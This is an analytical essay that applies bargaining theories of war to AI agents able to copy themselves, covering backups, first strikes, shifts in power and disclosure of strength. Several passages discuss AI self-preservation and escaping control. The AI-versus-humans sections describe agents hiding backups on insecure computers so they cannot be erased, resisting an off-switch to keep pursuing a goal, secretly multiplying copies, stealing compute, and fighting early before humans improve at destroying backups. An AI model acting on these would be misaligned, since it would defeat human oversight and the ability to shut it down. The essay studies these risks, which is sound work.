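When only costs are uncertain, some procedures can prevent war. An arbitrator could propose a split that matches the known odds, such as 60–40 if one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Both sides would prefer that to war however low their costs were, provided that fighting cost them something. But Fey and Ramsay show that if costs can be as low as zero, a procedure that guarantees peace must give a side with low costs the same expected settlement as one with high costs. A side can gain from having low costs only under a procedure that carries some risk of war, so an agent with low costs would have a reason to avoid the arbitrator.

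Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Fey and Ramsay give the example of the 1973 war. Egypt and Syria had little doubt beforehand that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. For this kind of uncertainty, Fey and Ramsay find that no voluntary procedure can guarantee peace if C is below a certain threshold.

The threshold depends on the chance of winning that the strongest possible version of each side would give itself against an opponent of unknown strength. It is the amount by which the two chances add up to more than 1. If the strongest A and the strongest B would each expect to win 55 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.10. If C is 0.10 and the sides have equal costs, both will always accept an even split. If C is 0.02 instead, the strongest version of each side needs 54 per cent of the prize, so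 no fixed split can satisfy both.

Fey and Ramsay suggest that a third country or an international organisation could close such a gap with a subsidy. In this example, a subsidy worth 8 per cent of the prize would be enough. Without one, every procedure leads to war at least some of the time, though the theorem does not determine how often.

These results assume that a crisis ends in either a settlement or a war. Kenkel and Schram (2023) add options between the two and find that a side that privately knows it has better prospects in war may be less likely to fight one. The published version of their paper, *Uncertainty in crisis bargaining with multiple policy options* (2024), lists sanctions, support for rebel groups and cyberattacks as examples. This may be because whatever improves a side's prospects in war can improve its other options even more. An agent with powerful cyber tools might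 use them to harass its opponent instead of starting a full-scale war.

### The evidence on trade and war

Most statistical studies find that countries that trade more with each other fight less. A typical study uses yearly data on pairs of countries to test whether closer economic ties go with fewer militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

Gartzke and colleagues studied pairs of countries that included a major power or shared a border, from 1951 to 1985. A new dispute began in 622 of the yearly observations. After allowing for other influences such as democracy, they found that countries with larger capital flows and fewer restrictions on capital tended to have fewer disputes. The standard measure of trade had a marginal effect or no detectable effect. They warn that the data come almost entirely from the Cold War, so the results may not apply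 to other periods.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that trade made conflict more likely, contrary to the assumption that it always promotes peace. Later researchers attributed much of the difference between her result and other studies' to how she measured interdependence and which pairs of countries she included. In a brief literature review, Polachek and Xiang side with the majority view that trade promotes peace, and they add that studies of foreign direct investment find the same effect.

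Even a reliable correlation would not show that the fear of losing trade deters war. Gartzke and colleagues describe an argument by the political scientist James Morrow that the causation can run the other way. Companies avoid trading where they expect trouble, so the pairs of countries most likely to fight may have little trade to lose. Similar interests may also lead countries both to trade more and to fight less. When Gartzke and colleagues added a measure of similar interests, most of their financial results survived, though some became weaker. Those results do not answer Morrow's objection, because investors can also foresee trouble and keep their money out.

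Trade may not stop when a war starts. Gartzke and colleagues cite evidence from Barbieri and Jack Levy that countries often keep trading with their enemies. In those cases, a war would cost less than the amount of prewar trade suggests.

*Military Spending and War* (2025) tests more directly whether costly wars are rarer, using 75 years of data on defence budgets and armed conflict. It finds that higher spending makes wars much bloodier. Higher spending does not affect the risk of conflict in the short run, but it leads to a small, lasting decline in the long run. This fits the idea that higher costs deter war, although military spending changes a country's strength as well as the cost of fighting it.

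Ruggiero estimates a model of conflict using international disputes between 1816 and 2014. Economic ties make other countries less willing to join a war, which keeps wars smaller but leads to more attacks. In this case, lower expected costs do seem to make fighting more common. The estimate depends on how the model describes countries' decisions about whether to join.

### How uncertainty compares with costs

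The theoretical results fit together once costs are set against uncertainty. When A is unsure only about B's costs, let L be the lowest combined cost that A thinks possible, which is A's own cost plus the bottom of B's range. Let S be the width of B's range. The earlier formula for the chance of war then simplifies to

½ × (1 − L/S),

and there is no war if L is at least as large as S.

When L is zero, war is as likely as not, as Gartzke expected. In Polachek and Xiang's version of the $100 example, trade raises L from $20 to $40 but leaves S at $40, because both sides know what the trade is worth. When only B values the prize more, A's cost stays the same, so S shrinks faster than L and the risk falls. A tenfold fall in every cost left the risk unchanged because it did not change the ratio between L and S.

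The ratio of costs to uncertainty, C/W, also determines the risk of war when A is unsure about B's strength. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a government that must divide resources with an opposing group of unknown military power. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when uncertainty is low but prefers to risk war when it is high, and any further uncertainty then makes war more likely.

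For an AI agent, the effect of lower costs therefore depends on what its opponents are unsure about. Suppose A doesn't know whether destroying an agent's hardware would end the agent or merely delay it, and puts the agent's cost of war between 0.05 and 0.35. If A's own cost is 0.05, the chance of war is one in three. The agent then proves that it has backups elsewhere, and A now puts its cost between 0.01 and 0.02. The agent has much less to lose, but A can no longer misjudge its cost by much, so A makes a demand the agent is sure to accept and there is no war.

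Suppose A knows the agent's costs but not its strength, and W is 0.2. Backups that cut the agent's cost from 0.2 to 0.015 reduce C from 0.25 to 0.065 but leave A just as uncertain about who would win, so the chance of war rises from zero to about two thirds.

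## Growing rivals, first strikes and prizes that cannot be split

In the models so far, wars started because at least one side lacked information about the other. But even if both sides know exactly the odds of winning and the losses each would suffer from fighting, they can still go to war if nobody can hold them to a deal. This happens more easily when those losses are smaller.

### Striking first

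Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Fear of retaliation often keeps people to a bargain, but here a successful first strike kills the person who would retaliate.

In the bargaining model, let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and ps its chance if B does. A will keep to a deal only if its share is at least pf − cA, because otherwise it would do better to attack. B will keep to it only if A's share is at most ps + cB. Both conditions can hold only if

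pf − ps ≤ C.

The advantage of attacking first therefore comes straight off the bargaining range.

Suppose two evenly matched sides each win 52.5 per cent of the time if they attack first and 47.5 per cent if the other side does. If C is 0.4 and they share that cost equally, both will keep to any deal that gives A between 32.5 and 67.5 per cent of the prize. If C is 0.02, each side needs at least 51.5 per cent to refrain from attacking, so together they need 103 per cent. Every possible split then gives at least one of them a reason to attack, even though both know that war would waste 2 per cent of the prize.

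A first-strike advantage too small to close the bargaining range still leaves less room for error. In the earlier model of mutual optimism, a five-point advantage raises the chance of an impasse at C = 0.1 from 8 to 24 per cent.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually matter in this indirect way. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and striking first became a concern only late in the crisis. C was very large in that case, though. When C is small, a modest first-strike advantage could close the bargaining range by itself.

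New weapons can also help attackers without changing the odds of winning, by making an attacker's losses smaller than a defender's. Fearon notes that this narrows the bargaining range but creates no commitment problem. Each side compares a deal with what it could get by attacking, so only the attacker's losses affect the range. If an attacker loses 1 per cent of the prize and a defender loses 30 per cent, the range is only two percentage points wide.

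Backups could make a first strike less useful by letting an agent keep fighting from copies stored elsewhere. If backups lower C from 0.10 to 0.06 but also reduce the first-strike advantage from eight points to one, the bargaining range widens from two points to five despite the lower C.

### When one side is growing stronger

A side may also fight because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon points out that it may fear the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. The rival can promise not to use its new strength, but it will have a strong incentive to break that promise. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war on its own.

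In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. In his model, two sides share a stream of benefits that arrives each year. They have complete information, but neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight to seize the whole stream permanently, but fighting destroys part of it.

Suppose side A is growing stronger relative to side B. To keep B from attacking now, A can give B all of this year's portion and promise it a share of later ones. But B will not believe a promise that leaves A with less than A could later get by fighting. If A's best credible offer is worth less to B than fighting now, B attacks. War therefore follows when the growth in what A can secure by force, after discounting for delay, exceeds the surplus that peace would save.

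The costs of fighting determine the size of that surplus. If war destroys a share C of every future portion, A's chance of winning rises by Δ, and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, the condition becomes

Δ × (1 − C) > C.

At C = 0.4, A's chance of winning would have to rise by 67 percentage points, which is impossible if the sides start out even. At C = 0.02, a rise of just over two percentage points is enough.

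Suppose C is 0.02 and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 55 per cent. If B fights now, it can expect 49 per cent of the stream. If it waits, A will insist on the 53.9 per cent it could then get by fighting, leaving B with 46.1 per cent. A can let B have everything in the first year, but that makes up for B's permanent loss only if B discounts the future by more than about 5 per cent a year.

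In Powell's version of the model, B, the declining side, makes the offers, so it keeps everything that peace saves in later years. In Fearon's version, the rising side, A, makes the demands, and high costs do much less to deter B from fighting. With the same five-point shift and C = 0.4, B expects 30 per cent of the stream if it fights at once. If it waits, it keeps 67 per cent in Powell's version but only 27 per cent in Fearon's. A patient B would therefore fight in Fearon's version despite the high cost, because A would later exploit B's wish to avoid that cost. At C = 0.02, peace saves so little that a patient B fights in both versions.

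Copyable agents might shift power quickly. A country needs years to train more soldiers, while a copy of a trained agent can start work as soon as it has hardware to run on. Suppose an agent's strength is proportional to its number of copies, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. Starting from even odds, an agent that doubles its copies raises its chance of winning to 67 per cent. By Powell's condition, a patient opponent would rather attack first if war destroys less than about 14 per cent of the prize. At C = 0.02, a 10 per cent increase in copies would be enough to make the opponent prefer attacking first. These figures probably overstate the danger, since extra copies need chips and electricity and may add little to an agent's ability to fight.

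An agent can also choose not to multiply. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not from uncontrolled economic growth. The threat of preventive war deters an investment that rivals can see, and peace prevails. If rivals can't see whether there is an investment, they may attack without conclusive evidence of one.

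When conflict costs are low, a weaker suspicion can be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose B fears that an agent is secretly doubling its copies. In Powell's version of the model, a patient B would attack at C = 0.1 only if it thought this at least 67 per cent likely. At C = 0.02, 12 per cent would be enough. Outsiders can often see a new data centre being built, but they might not notice extra copies running on existing machines. An agent that could prove how many copies it was running would remove one reason to attack it.

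A rising side has other ways to reassure its rival. Fearon notes that it can give away or limit the sources of its new strength. It might also borrow against its future gains to pay the declining side more today. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the bargaining model and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, and that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous.

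All of this assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. If a defeated agent could return from a hidden backup, its opponent would gain less by winning and would have less reason to start a preventive war.

Sometimes the disputed prize is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because Finnish leaders believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Likewise, an AI agent that received computing power in a dispute could use it to run more copies of itself.

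In Powell's model, the sides avoid war as long as each small concession changes their chances of winning only slightly. If the sides are patient, war becomes certain when a concession shifts those chances by more than C/(1 − C). Powell considers shifts of that size less plausible in disputes over territory. But at C = 0.02 the threshold is only about two percentage points, and conceding a single large data centre might exceed it.

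### Prizes that come in lumps

A narrow bargaining range is also a problem when the sides can't divide the prize finely. Suppose A and B are fighting over five equally valuable islands and have even odds of winning. If C is 0.4, both sides will accept any deal that gives A between 30 and 70 per cent, so A can take two or three islands. If C is 0.02, A's share has to be between 49 and 51 per cent, and no whole number of islands falls in that range. If A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, half of such disputes have no acceptable split at C = 0.1, and 90 per cent have none at C = 0.02.

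Fearon suggests several ways to settle disputes over prizes that cannot be split. One side can take the extra island and, in return, pay for it or give way on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. The sides can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families.

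These solutions often fail in practice. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody proposed that the candidates take turns as king. Fearon adds that nationalism made it harder for leaders to trade territory as earlier princes had done.

Powell argues that bargaining over an indivisible prize fails because of a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer drawing lots with the same odds as a war to fighting, since each would have the same chance of winning without the damage of a war. But neither can commit to accepting a loss, because the loser can still fight. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterward.

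The loser of a draw has more reason to ignore the result when it would lose little by fighting. With an even chance of winning a war, it would gain nothing by fighting if its losses from the war equalled at least half the value of the prize. If those losses equalled only 1 per cent of the prize's value, it could expect a net gain of 49 per cent of that value. Agents that would lose little in a war could therefore draw lots safely only if someone else enforced the result.

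### When peace costs more than war

In the basic model, peace has no costs, but in practice the sides may have to keep armies or inspect each other to maintain it. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) shows that these costs are enough on their own to cause a war if and only if they exceed the costs of fighting.

Suppose keeping the peace uses up a share K of the prize, leaving 1 − K to divide. The two sides could together expect 1 − C from a war, so both can do at least as well in peace only if K is no larger than C. If arms and inspections use up 5 per cent of the prize, they hardly matter when C = 0.4, but when C = 0.02 the two sides can expect more in total from war (0.98) than from peace (0.95). Inspections that prevent a surprise attack or reveal how many copies an agent is running could therefore use up more of the prize than a war would.

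President Eisenhower apparently believed that deterring the Soviet Union would work, but in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Coe similarly attributes the Iraq War that began in 2003 to the cost of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq.

On this account, a war can leave both sides better off than the peace it replaces, and raising the cost of war can hurt them. If peace costs 5 per cent of the prize and war costs 2 per cent, raising the cost of war to 6 per cent prevents the war, but the sides now lose 5 per cent instead of 2, though bystanders might still be better off. Coe counts any costs of peace that continue after a war as part of the cost of the war. Fighting an agent would therefore save less if the winner still had to guard against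 its surviving copies.

*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that decide each year how much of their income to spend on weapons, observe each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. In the basic version of the model, they can't negotiate.

If war is expensive enough, the countries can live in peace without weapons. If it is very cheap, both may arm heavily and then fight at once, so that they don't have to keep paying for weapons. In one example, unarmed peace is possible if war costs each country at least half a year's income, and an outcome in which war is certain is possible if it costs less than an eighth. In that outcome, each country spends three eighths of its income on arms before it attacks.

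Between those extremes, war breaks out in some years and not in others. Some countries arm lightly and risk being attacked, some arm just enough to deter an attack, and others arm heavily enough to attack the lightly armed. Attacks happen only when a heavily armed country meets a lightly armed one. A lower cost of war encourages heavy arming but discourages light arming, so Jackson and Morelli can't say whether it makes fighting more or less common in this range.

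Letting countries negotiate after they arm does not remove the problem. In a simplified version with three levels of arms, Jackson and Morelli find that a better chance of a binding settlement makes war less common overall. But more countries then arm heavily, hoping to be paid for not attacking, and fewer choose the middle level that deters attacks. War therefore becomes more likely when a settlement is impossible, and until the chance of a settlement passes a certain point, the countries are no better off on average.

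Arms make war more destructive but also make peace more expensive, so they need not widen the bargaining range by much. This might help explain why *Military Spending and War*, by Benmelech and Monteiro, found that higher spending deters little conflict, though the effect may be larger between countries than within them.

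## Which costs fall for an agent that can be copied

An agent that can restart from a backup loses less if it is destroyed in a conflict, but war has other costs. Armies lose equipment, time and unfinished work, governments lose the trust of others, and enemies retaliate. Backups reduce some of these losses and barely affect others, and every extra copy is one more that an enemy could steal.

### Lives and the fear of death

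The argument that copyable agents have little to lose grew out of work on whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other with a first strike, but retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. If the attackers are individuals who care about their own survival, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. Shulman argues that a superorganism would see the same losses as no worse than an ordinary day, because its members could save an emulation's state when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state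 for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards.

Emulations of people would have to be willing to be deleted and replaced by copies. Some might believe that they survive as long as a sufficiently similar mind carries on, so being restored from last night's backup would be no worse than forgetting what had happened since. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other emulations might consider deletion to be death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do, provided that other copies continued their projects. Shulman expects competition to favour emulations that accept deletion, because they would get more work out of the same computers and could outbid everyone else for hardware.

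In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of brain emulations, or ems. Drawing on the book, Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* predicts strong selection against ems that refuse to make short-lived copies of themselves. Oesterheld thinks ems would probably mind the death of one copy very little but would still want at least one to survive. Hanson does not expect copies to resist being ended, but Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes a huge potential source of conflict, since each copy would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity.

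Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow very large. In his reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies doing different jobs would adapt to those jobs and might come to want different things, and that finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy before its values have time to change. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what many specialised copies have learned into a single mind. An agent can therefore keep its copies disposable by deleting them early, but it loses much of what they would have learned. Some copies that live longer may start to care about their own survival, which would make their deaths a loss again.

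In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. An AI agent that does not imitate a human brain might not fear death. If it had a goal, it would still have a reason to avoid destruction, because it could rarely achieve that goal after ceasing to exist. Goldstein gives this as a reason why AI systems might resist an off-switch. Such an agent would lose little if a war destroyed one copy and another took over its work, but a war that destroyed every copy would end its chance to advance its goal.

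### Hardware, work and time

Shulman's comparison with everyday deletion omits the loss of hardware. When a superorganism deletes a copy at the end of a task, it frees a computer for the next copy, whereas a bomb that destroys a data centre destroys the computers too. Shulman does say that the survivors would build new hardware with the spoils of war, but this assumes that they win and can build quickly.

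He has in mind an economy that might double every few weeks. If it doubles every three weeks, an attacker that has lost 90 per cent of its economy can recover in about ten weeks. At 3 per cent growth a year, which is closer to the human rate, recovery would take about 78 years. Even in the fast case, a rival that stayed out of the war would have grown tenfold by the time the attacker recovered.

Cheap copying may make hardware the main cost of having a workforce. Shulman expects owners to keep copying emulations until their wages only just cover the cost of the computing power needed to run them. An agent in such an economy could copy its software for almost nothing, but it would have no spare machines to run the copies on. If it lost half its data centres, it would lose about half its workforce, however many backups it had.

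The essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* considers rival states that each control an AI with broadly human abilities. It lists free replication as one reason the cost of conflict could fall. But it also describes a war of constant small attacks, each just below the level the other side would notice. If the AI needs a great deal of computing power, such a war would be a huge drain on resources, which might limit how intense the fighting could become.

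Backups limit how much work an agent can lose. One that saves its state every hour loses at most an hour of progress when a machine fails. Backups protect less if the agent has thousands of specialised copies but backs up only the original. Restoring the original would not recover what the copies had learned, so each copy would need its own recent backup.

A fast-growing agent also loses more when war interrupts its growth. If its resources double every four weeks, a two-week pause leaves it with 29 per cent less than it would have had. The same pause would leave an economy growing at 3 per cent a year with about 0.1 per cent less. AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, as Goldstein notes, so a war between them could be short. But even a one-day pause would leave the fast-growing agent with 2.4 per cent less.

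### The chance of losing every copy

A simple sum shows how much depends on whether at least one copy survives. Suppose an agent and an opponent dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the agent loses hardware worth 1 and recent work worth 0.1. It loses a further 100 if the war destroys every copy. If the chance of that is q, the agent's expected cost is

1 + 0.1 + 100q.

When q is 0.1 per cent, the cost is 1.2. When q is 5 per cent, the cost is 6.1, of which 5 comes from the small chance of total destruction. An agent with no backups that was sure to be destroyed if it lost an evenly matched war would have a cost of 51.1. Backups therefore cut the cost to roughly a fortieth of that when q is 0.1 per cent, and to roughly an eighth when q is 5 per cent.

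At even odds, the agent will accept any share above 43.9 if q is 5 per cent and its cost is 6.1, but only shares above 48.8 if q is 0.1 per cent and its cost is 1.2. An opponent who believes that q is 5 per cent might therefore offer 45. If q is really 0.1 per cent, the agent will refuse and fight. Neither side would have much evidence about q, because nobody has fought a war against an agent of this kind.

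The figure of 100 for total destruction stands for everything the agent could have achieved after the dispute. An agent with a long future and an ambitious goal might put this at 1,000. Its cost would then be 2.1 when q is 0.1 per cent and 51.1 when q is 5 per cent, as high as for the agent without backups. At the other extreme, an agent that only wants to see a forest protected might lose nothing by its own destruction if others would protect the forest just as well. Its cost would be 1.1 whatever the value of q. (These sums assume that the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent would give more weight to the small chance of losing everything.)

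An AI system with many backups could have a very low q. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests, in a passage quoted in *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, that an AI system could hide thousands of backups on insecure computers around the world. He thinks it would then be practically impossible to destroy, since nobody could get every hard drive erased.

If an enemy has to find each copy separately, a few backups are enough to keep the agent's cost low. Suppose there are three, and the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all three is 0.8 per cent, which gives the agent a cost of 1.9. But identical copies share the same weaknesses. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy knows of a flaw that lets it erase every copy at once, q cannot fall below 5 per cent and the cost cannot fall below 6.1, even with a thousand backups.

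Copies may also be close together. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that the ems in Hanson's book might all live in a few giant cities, where a few large bombs could kill the entire population. AI agents that need large data centres could be vulnerable in the same way.

A hidden backup also needs a machine that can run it. If a war destroyed all the suitable data centres, the agent would still exist but could do nothing, perhaps for years. If the chance of this is 5 per cent and the agent counts it as a loss of 80, its expected cost of war rises by 4, from 1.2 to 5.2.

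### Stolen copies

An enemy might prefer to capture a copy intact. The enemy could then put it to work, search it for secrets and weaknesses, or alter its goals and send it back. Shulman expects emulations to be more tempting to steal than any software today, because their labour would make up so much of what businesses spend. Hanson thinks emulations would need property rights partly to keep other emulations from robbing or enslaving them.

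*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) suggests that the danger from emulations depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if others can easily steal it. Theft could also lower the cost of war for an agent that is good at stealing computing power, because it could replace destroyed machines at someone else's expense.

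More backups make total destruction less likely but theft more likely. Suppose an agent keeps each copy at a separate site, and the enemy has a one in ten chance of capturing each site. As before, the agent loses 1.1 in hardware and work, plus another 100 if the enemy captures every copy. It also loses 10 if the enemy captures any copy.

| Number of copies | Chance that the enemy takes all of them | Chance that the enemy takes at least one | Agent's cost |
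|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 12.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.2 |
| 10 | almost zero | 65% | 7.6 |

A second copy cuts the cost by two thirds, and a third makes almost no difference. After that, each new copy raises the risk of theft more than it lowers the risk of destruction. Encryption would help, because a thief can't use an encrypted copy without the key. But the agent would then have to protect the key, and losing it would be as bad as losing all the encrypted copies.

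An enemy could also hold a captured copy hostage. Threatening to delete it would have little effect on an agent that deletes copies every day. Threatening to alter it, or to make it work against the agent's own goal, could be more serious. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* describes a related danger for emulated people, who could suffer destructive editing if they had no legal protection. An agent that cared about its copies' welfare, as emulated people well might, would also be vulnerable to threats to mistreat them.

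A captured copy might also reveal the agent's reservation value. The opponent could keep restarting it from the same state, raising the offer slightly each time, until it accepted. If the agent will accept 48.8 and the opponent would rather pay 70 than fight, an opponent who knew this could offer 49 and keep nearly all of the gain from peace. The agent would end up with less money, but war would be less likely.

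### Retaliation and reputation

Human states show restraint in war partly because their enemies could attack their cities in return. Goldstein argues that this restraint might be missing in a war between humans and AI. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, so humans could not threaten comparable retaliation. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect AI systems. The data centres they run on may also be in human cities, where humans could not bomb them without killing many of their own people.

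These points affect the bargaining range in different ways. An agent with no cities to lose has a lower cost of fighting, which narrows the range. If humans can reach its hardware only by destroying their own neighbourhoods, their cost of fighting rises. This widens the range in the agent's favour, because humans will give up more to avoid a war.

The lack of anything to hold hostage could also make a war harder to limit. Goldstein gives an example in which each side receives 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the payoffs are shares of a prize worth 1, a limited war destroys 0.2 of it and a total war destroys 0.8. Two sides that expected a total war would have a much wider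 range of acceptable deals, and much more to lose if they failed to agree on one.

Goldstein proposes to give AI systems something comparable to lose. Humans could grant them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The two sides could also publish a price list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he adapts from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard. But a cluster is easier to replace than a city full of people. If the agent has backups elsewhere and could rebuild the cluster in a few weeks, the threat to destroy it would do little to deter the agent.

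Copying might increase the reputational cost of conflict. Shulman points out that copies made from the same saved state start out with the same motives and loyalties. If one of them breaks a deal, trading partners therefore have reason to distrust all of them, and thousands of copies might lose their contracts. This matters only if the agent benefits from being trusted. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans, which would give them more to lose in a war. A copy that could resume work under a false name would escape much of this cost, though it would also lose any good reputation it had earned.

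### When the agent's preferences are the problem

Backups reduce what an agent loses in a war. An agent can also be quick to fight because of its preferences, even if it has no backups and a war would badly damage it. Spite and a taste for risk can both have this effect, and Clifton adds unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than settle for less than it wants. If two such agents each insist on 60 per cent of a prize, no deal is possible, however much damage a war would do.

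In Fearon's $100 example, where fighting costs each side $20, an ordinary player A accepts anything above $30. Now suppose A is spiteful, so that every dollar B receives bothers A as much as losing 50 cents. If they fight, each side ends up with $30 on average, which A values at $30 − $15 = $15. A deal that gives A $40 and B $60 is worth only $40 − $30 = $10 to A, so A would rather fight. A therefore holds out for at least $43.33, and the bargaining range shrinks from $40 to about $27, although the war would do as much damage as before.

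If one side counts each dollar the other receives as a loss of s dollars, the bargaining range shrinks from C to C/(1 + s). Backups can shrink it further. If A also has backups that cut its own loss from $20 to $1, fighting leaves A with $49 on average and B with $30. A values that outcome at $34, which is $49 minus half of B's $30, so it demands at least $56 to settle. At even odds, an ordinary agent with backups would accept a little less than half, but the spiteful one wants more than half because settling means giving up the satisfaction of seeing B lose $20.

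Superorganisms might accept enormous casualties without any taste for danger, simply because they lose little from them. Spite needs different remedies, because protecting or destroying backups does not reduce it. Clifton suggests that developers should find and remove training environments that reward spite, and use adversarial training to remove behaviour that leads to conflict. He adds that an AI that learns its preferences from human behaviour might copy biases towards conflict that people would not endorse on reflection.

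Designers might also use preferences to make conflict less harmful without shrinking the range. Clifton mentions a proposal to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it takes a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseers care about. An opponent could then pressure the AI by threatening to simulate clouds. The AI would still bargain as though it had a lot to lose, but nobody would suffer if the opponent carried out the threat.

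### Who bears the costs

Many AI agents will belong to companies or governments, and the costs that matter are those that fall on whoever decides whether to fight. Suppose the agent in the backup example makes that decision, but it runs on a company's machines and the company replaces any that a war destroys. The company then bears the hardware loss. When q is 0.1 per cent, the agent's own cost drops from 1.2 to 0.2, unless waiting for new machines sets back its goal.

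If a government owns the agents and makes the decision, it bears the whole 1.2, and it also has citizens to protect. If a war between its agents and an enemy's has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an attack on its cities, which it would count as a loss of 100, its expected cost rises to 11.2, nearly all of it from the danger to people. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* makes a similar point about states. Leaders may expect a war that starts in cyberspace to have a low cost because they expect it to stay there, but the actual cost depends on whether it spreads. A country that attacks a nuclear power's AI programme also risks nuclear retaliation.

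Leaders might still act on the lower figure. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) is sceptical that unmanned forces will bring fewer casualties and less human error. It contrasts this prediction with the motives Thucydides saw behind war: fear, honour and interest. Leaders who replace soldiers with machines still have these motives, and they could lose a reason to hesitate if the deaths of their own soldiers had restrained them.

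The range also depends on how many sides can copy themselves. A human opponent's costs keep the range fairly wide, but between two copyable agents with costs of 1.2 each, the range is only 2.4. If each agent faces a 5 per cent chance of losing all its copies, the range is 12.2, about five times as wide.

Humans could try to widen the bargaining range by getting better at finding and destroying backups. If this raised q from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the least the agent would accept would fall from 48.8 to 43.9. But an agent that expected this would have a reason to fight early, as would any side that expects to be weaker later.

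## Whether copyable agents would also misjudge less

An agent that can copy itself loses less in a fight. It could also give a rival a copy to examine, which an army cannot do. If such inspections made rivals much better at judging each other, fights could become rarer even though each side would lose less in them.

When A is unsure how strong B is, the chance of war is 1 − C/W, so copying makes war less likely only if it reduces errors (W) by a larger proportion than costs (C). If backups cut C by 90%, for example, W has to fall by more than 90%.

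### Opening the code to a rival

Clifton suggests that an AI system could let a counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart understood what commitments the system had made. The counterpart could also run the copy in mock battles to see how well it fights.

A strong agent often has good reason to allow this. Suppose B can prove its strength without giving anything up. The strongest versions of B will do so to get better terms. A then knows that a silent B is not among the strongest, and offers it less. The strongest of the remaining versions then gain by proving their strength, and so on until only the weakest stay silent. Economists call this unravelling, and it can fully reveal B's strength to A even though nobody forces B to disclose it.

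Unravelling can stop early if proof takes a lot of resources to produce, or if A doesn't know whether B can provide it, because a silent B might still be strong. Unravelling can also hurt the side that has the information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI can prove to an attacker that a defender is strong. The AI does this whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the defender is weak, which invites a major attack. The defender would do better on average if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent.

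### Disclosure on condition of a deal

An agent that proves its strength may also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, add this problem to Slantchev and Tarar's model of war. In an illustrative version, B wins a war 60 per cent of the time if strong and 40 per cent if weak. A thinks each type is equally likely, and fighting costs each side 0.01. A offers B 0.39, the least that a weak B would accept. A strong B expects 0.59 from a war, so it fights.

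B also has a weak point in one of two places. A doesn't know which, and it would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it could gain from one on the right place, so it doesn't guess. But inspectors who came to measure B's strength would also find the weak point. If a strong B let them in, A would raise its offer to 0.59 and then attack the weak point anyway. If B lost 0.05 in that attack, it would end up with 0.54, which is less than it would get by keeping the inspectors out and going to war.

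DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for B to disclose its information only if A has already bound itself to a deal:

1. Each side adopts a binding procedure that can read the other side's procedure before it acts.
2. A's procedure commits A to give B 0.6 if B proves to be strong, and not to attack the weak point whatever A learns.
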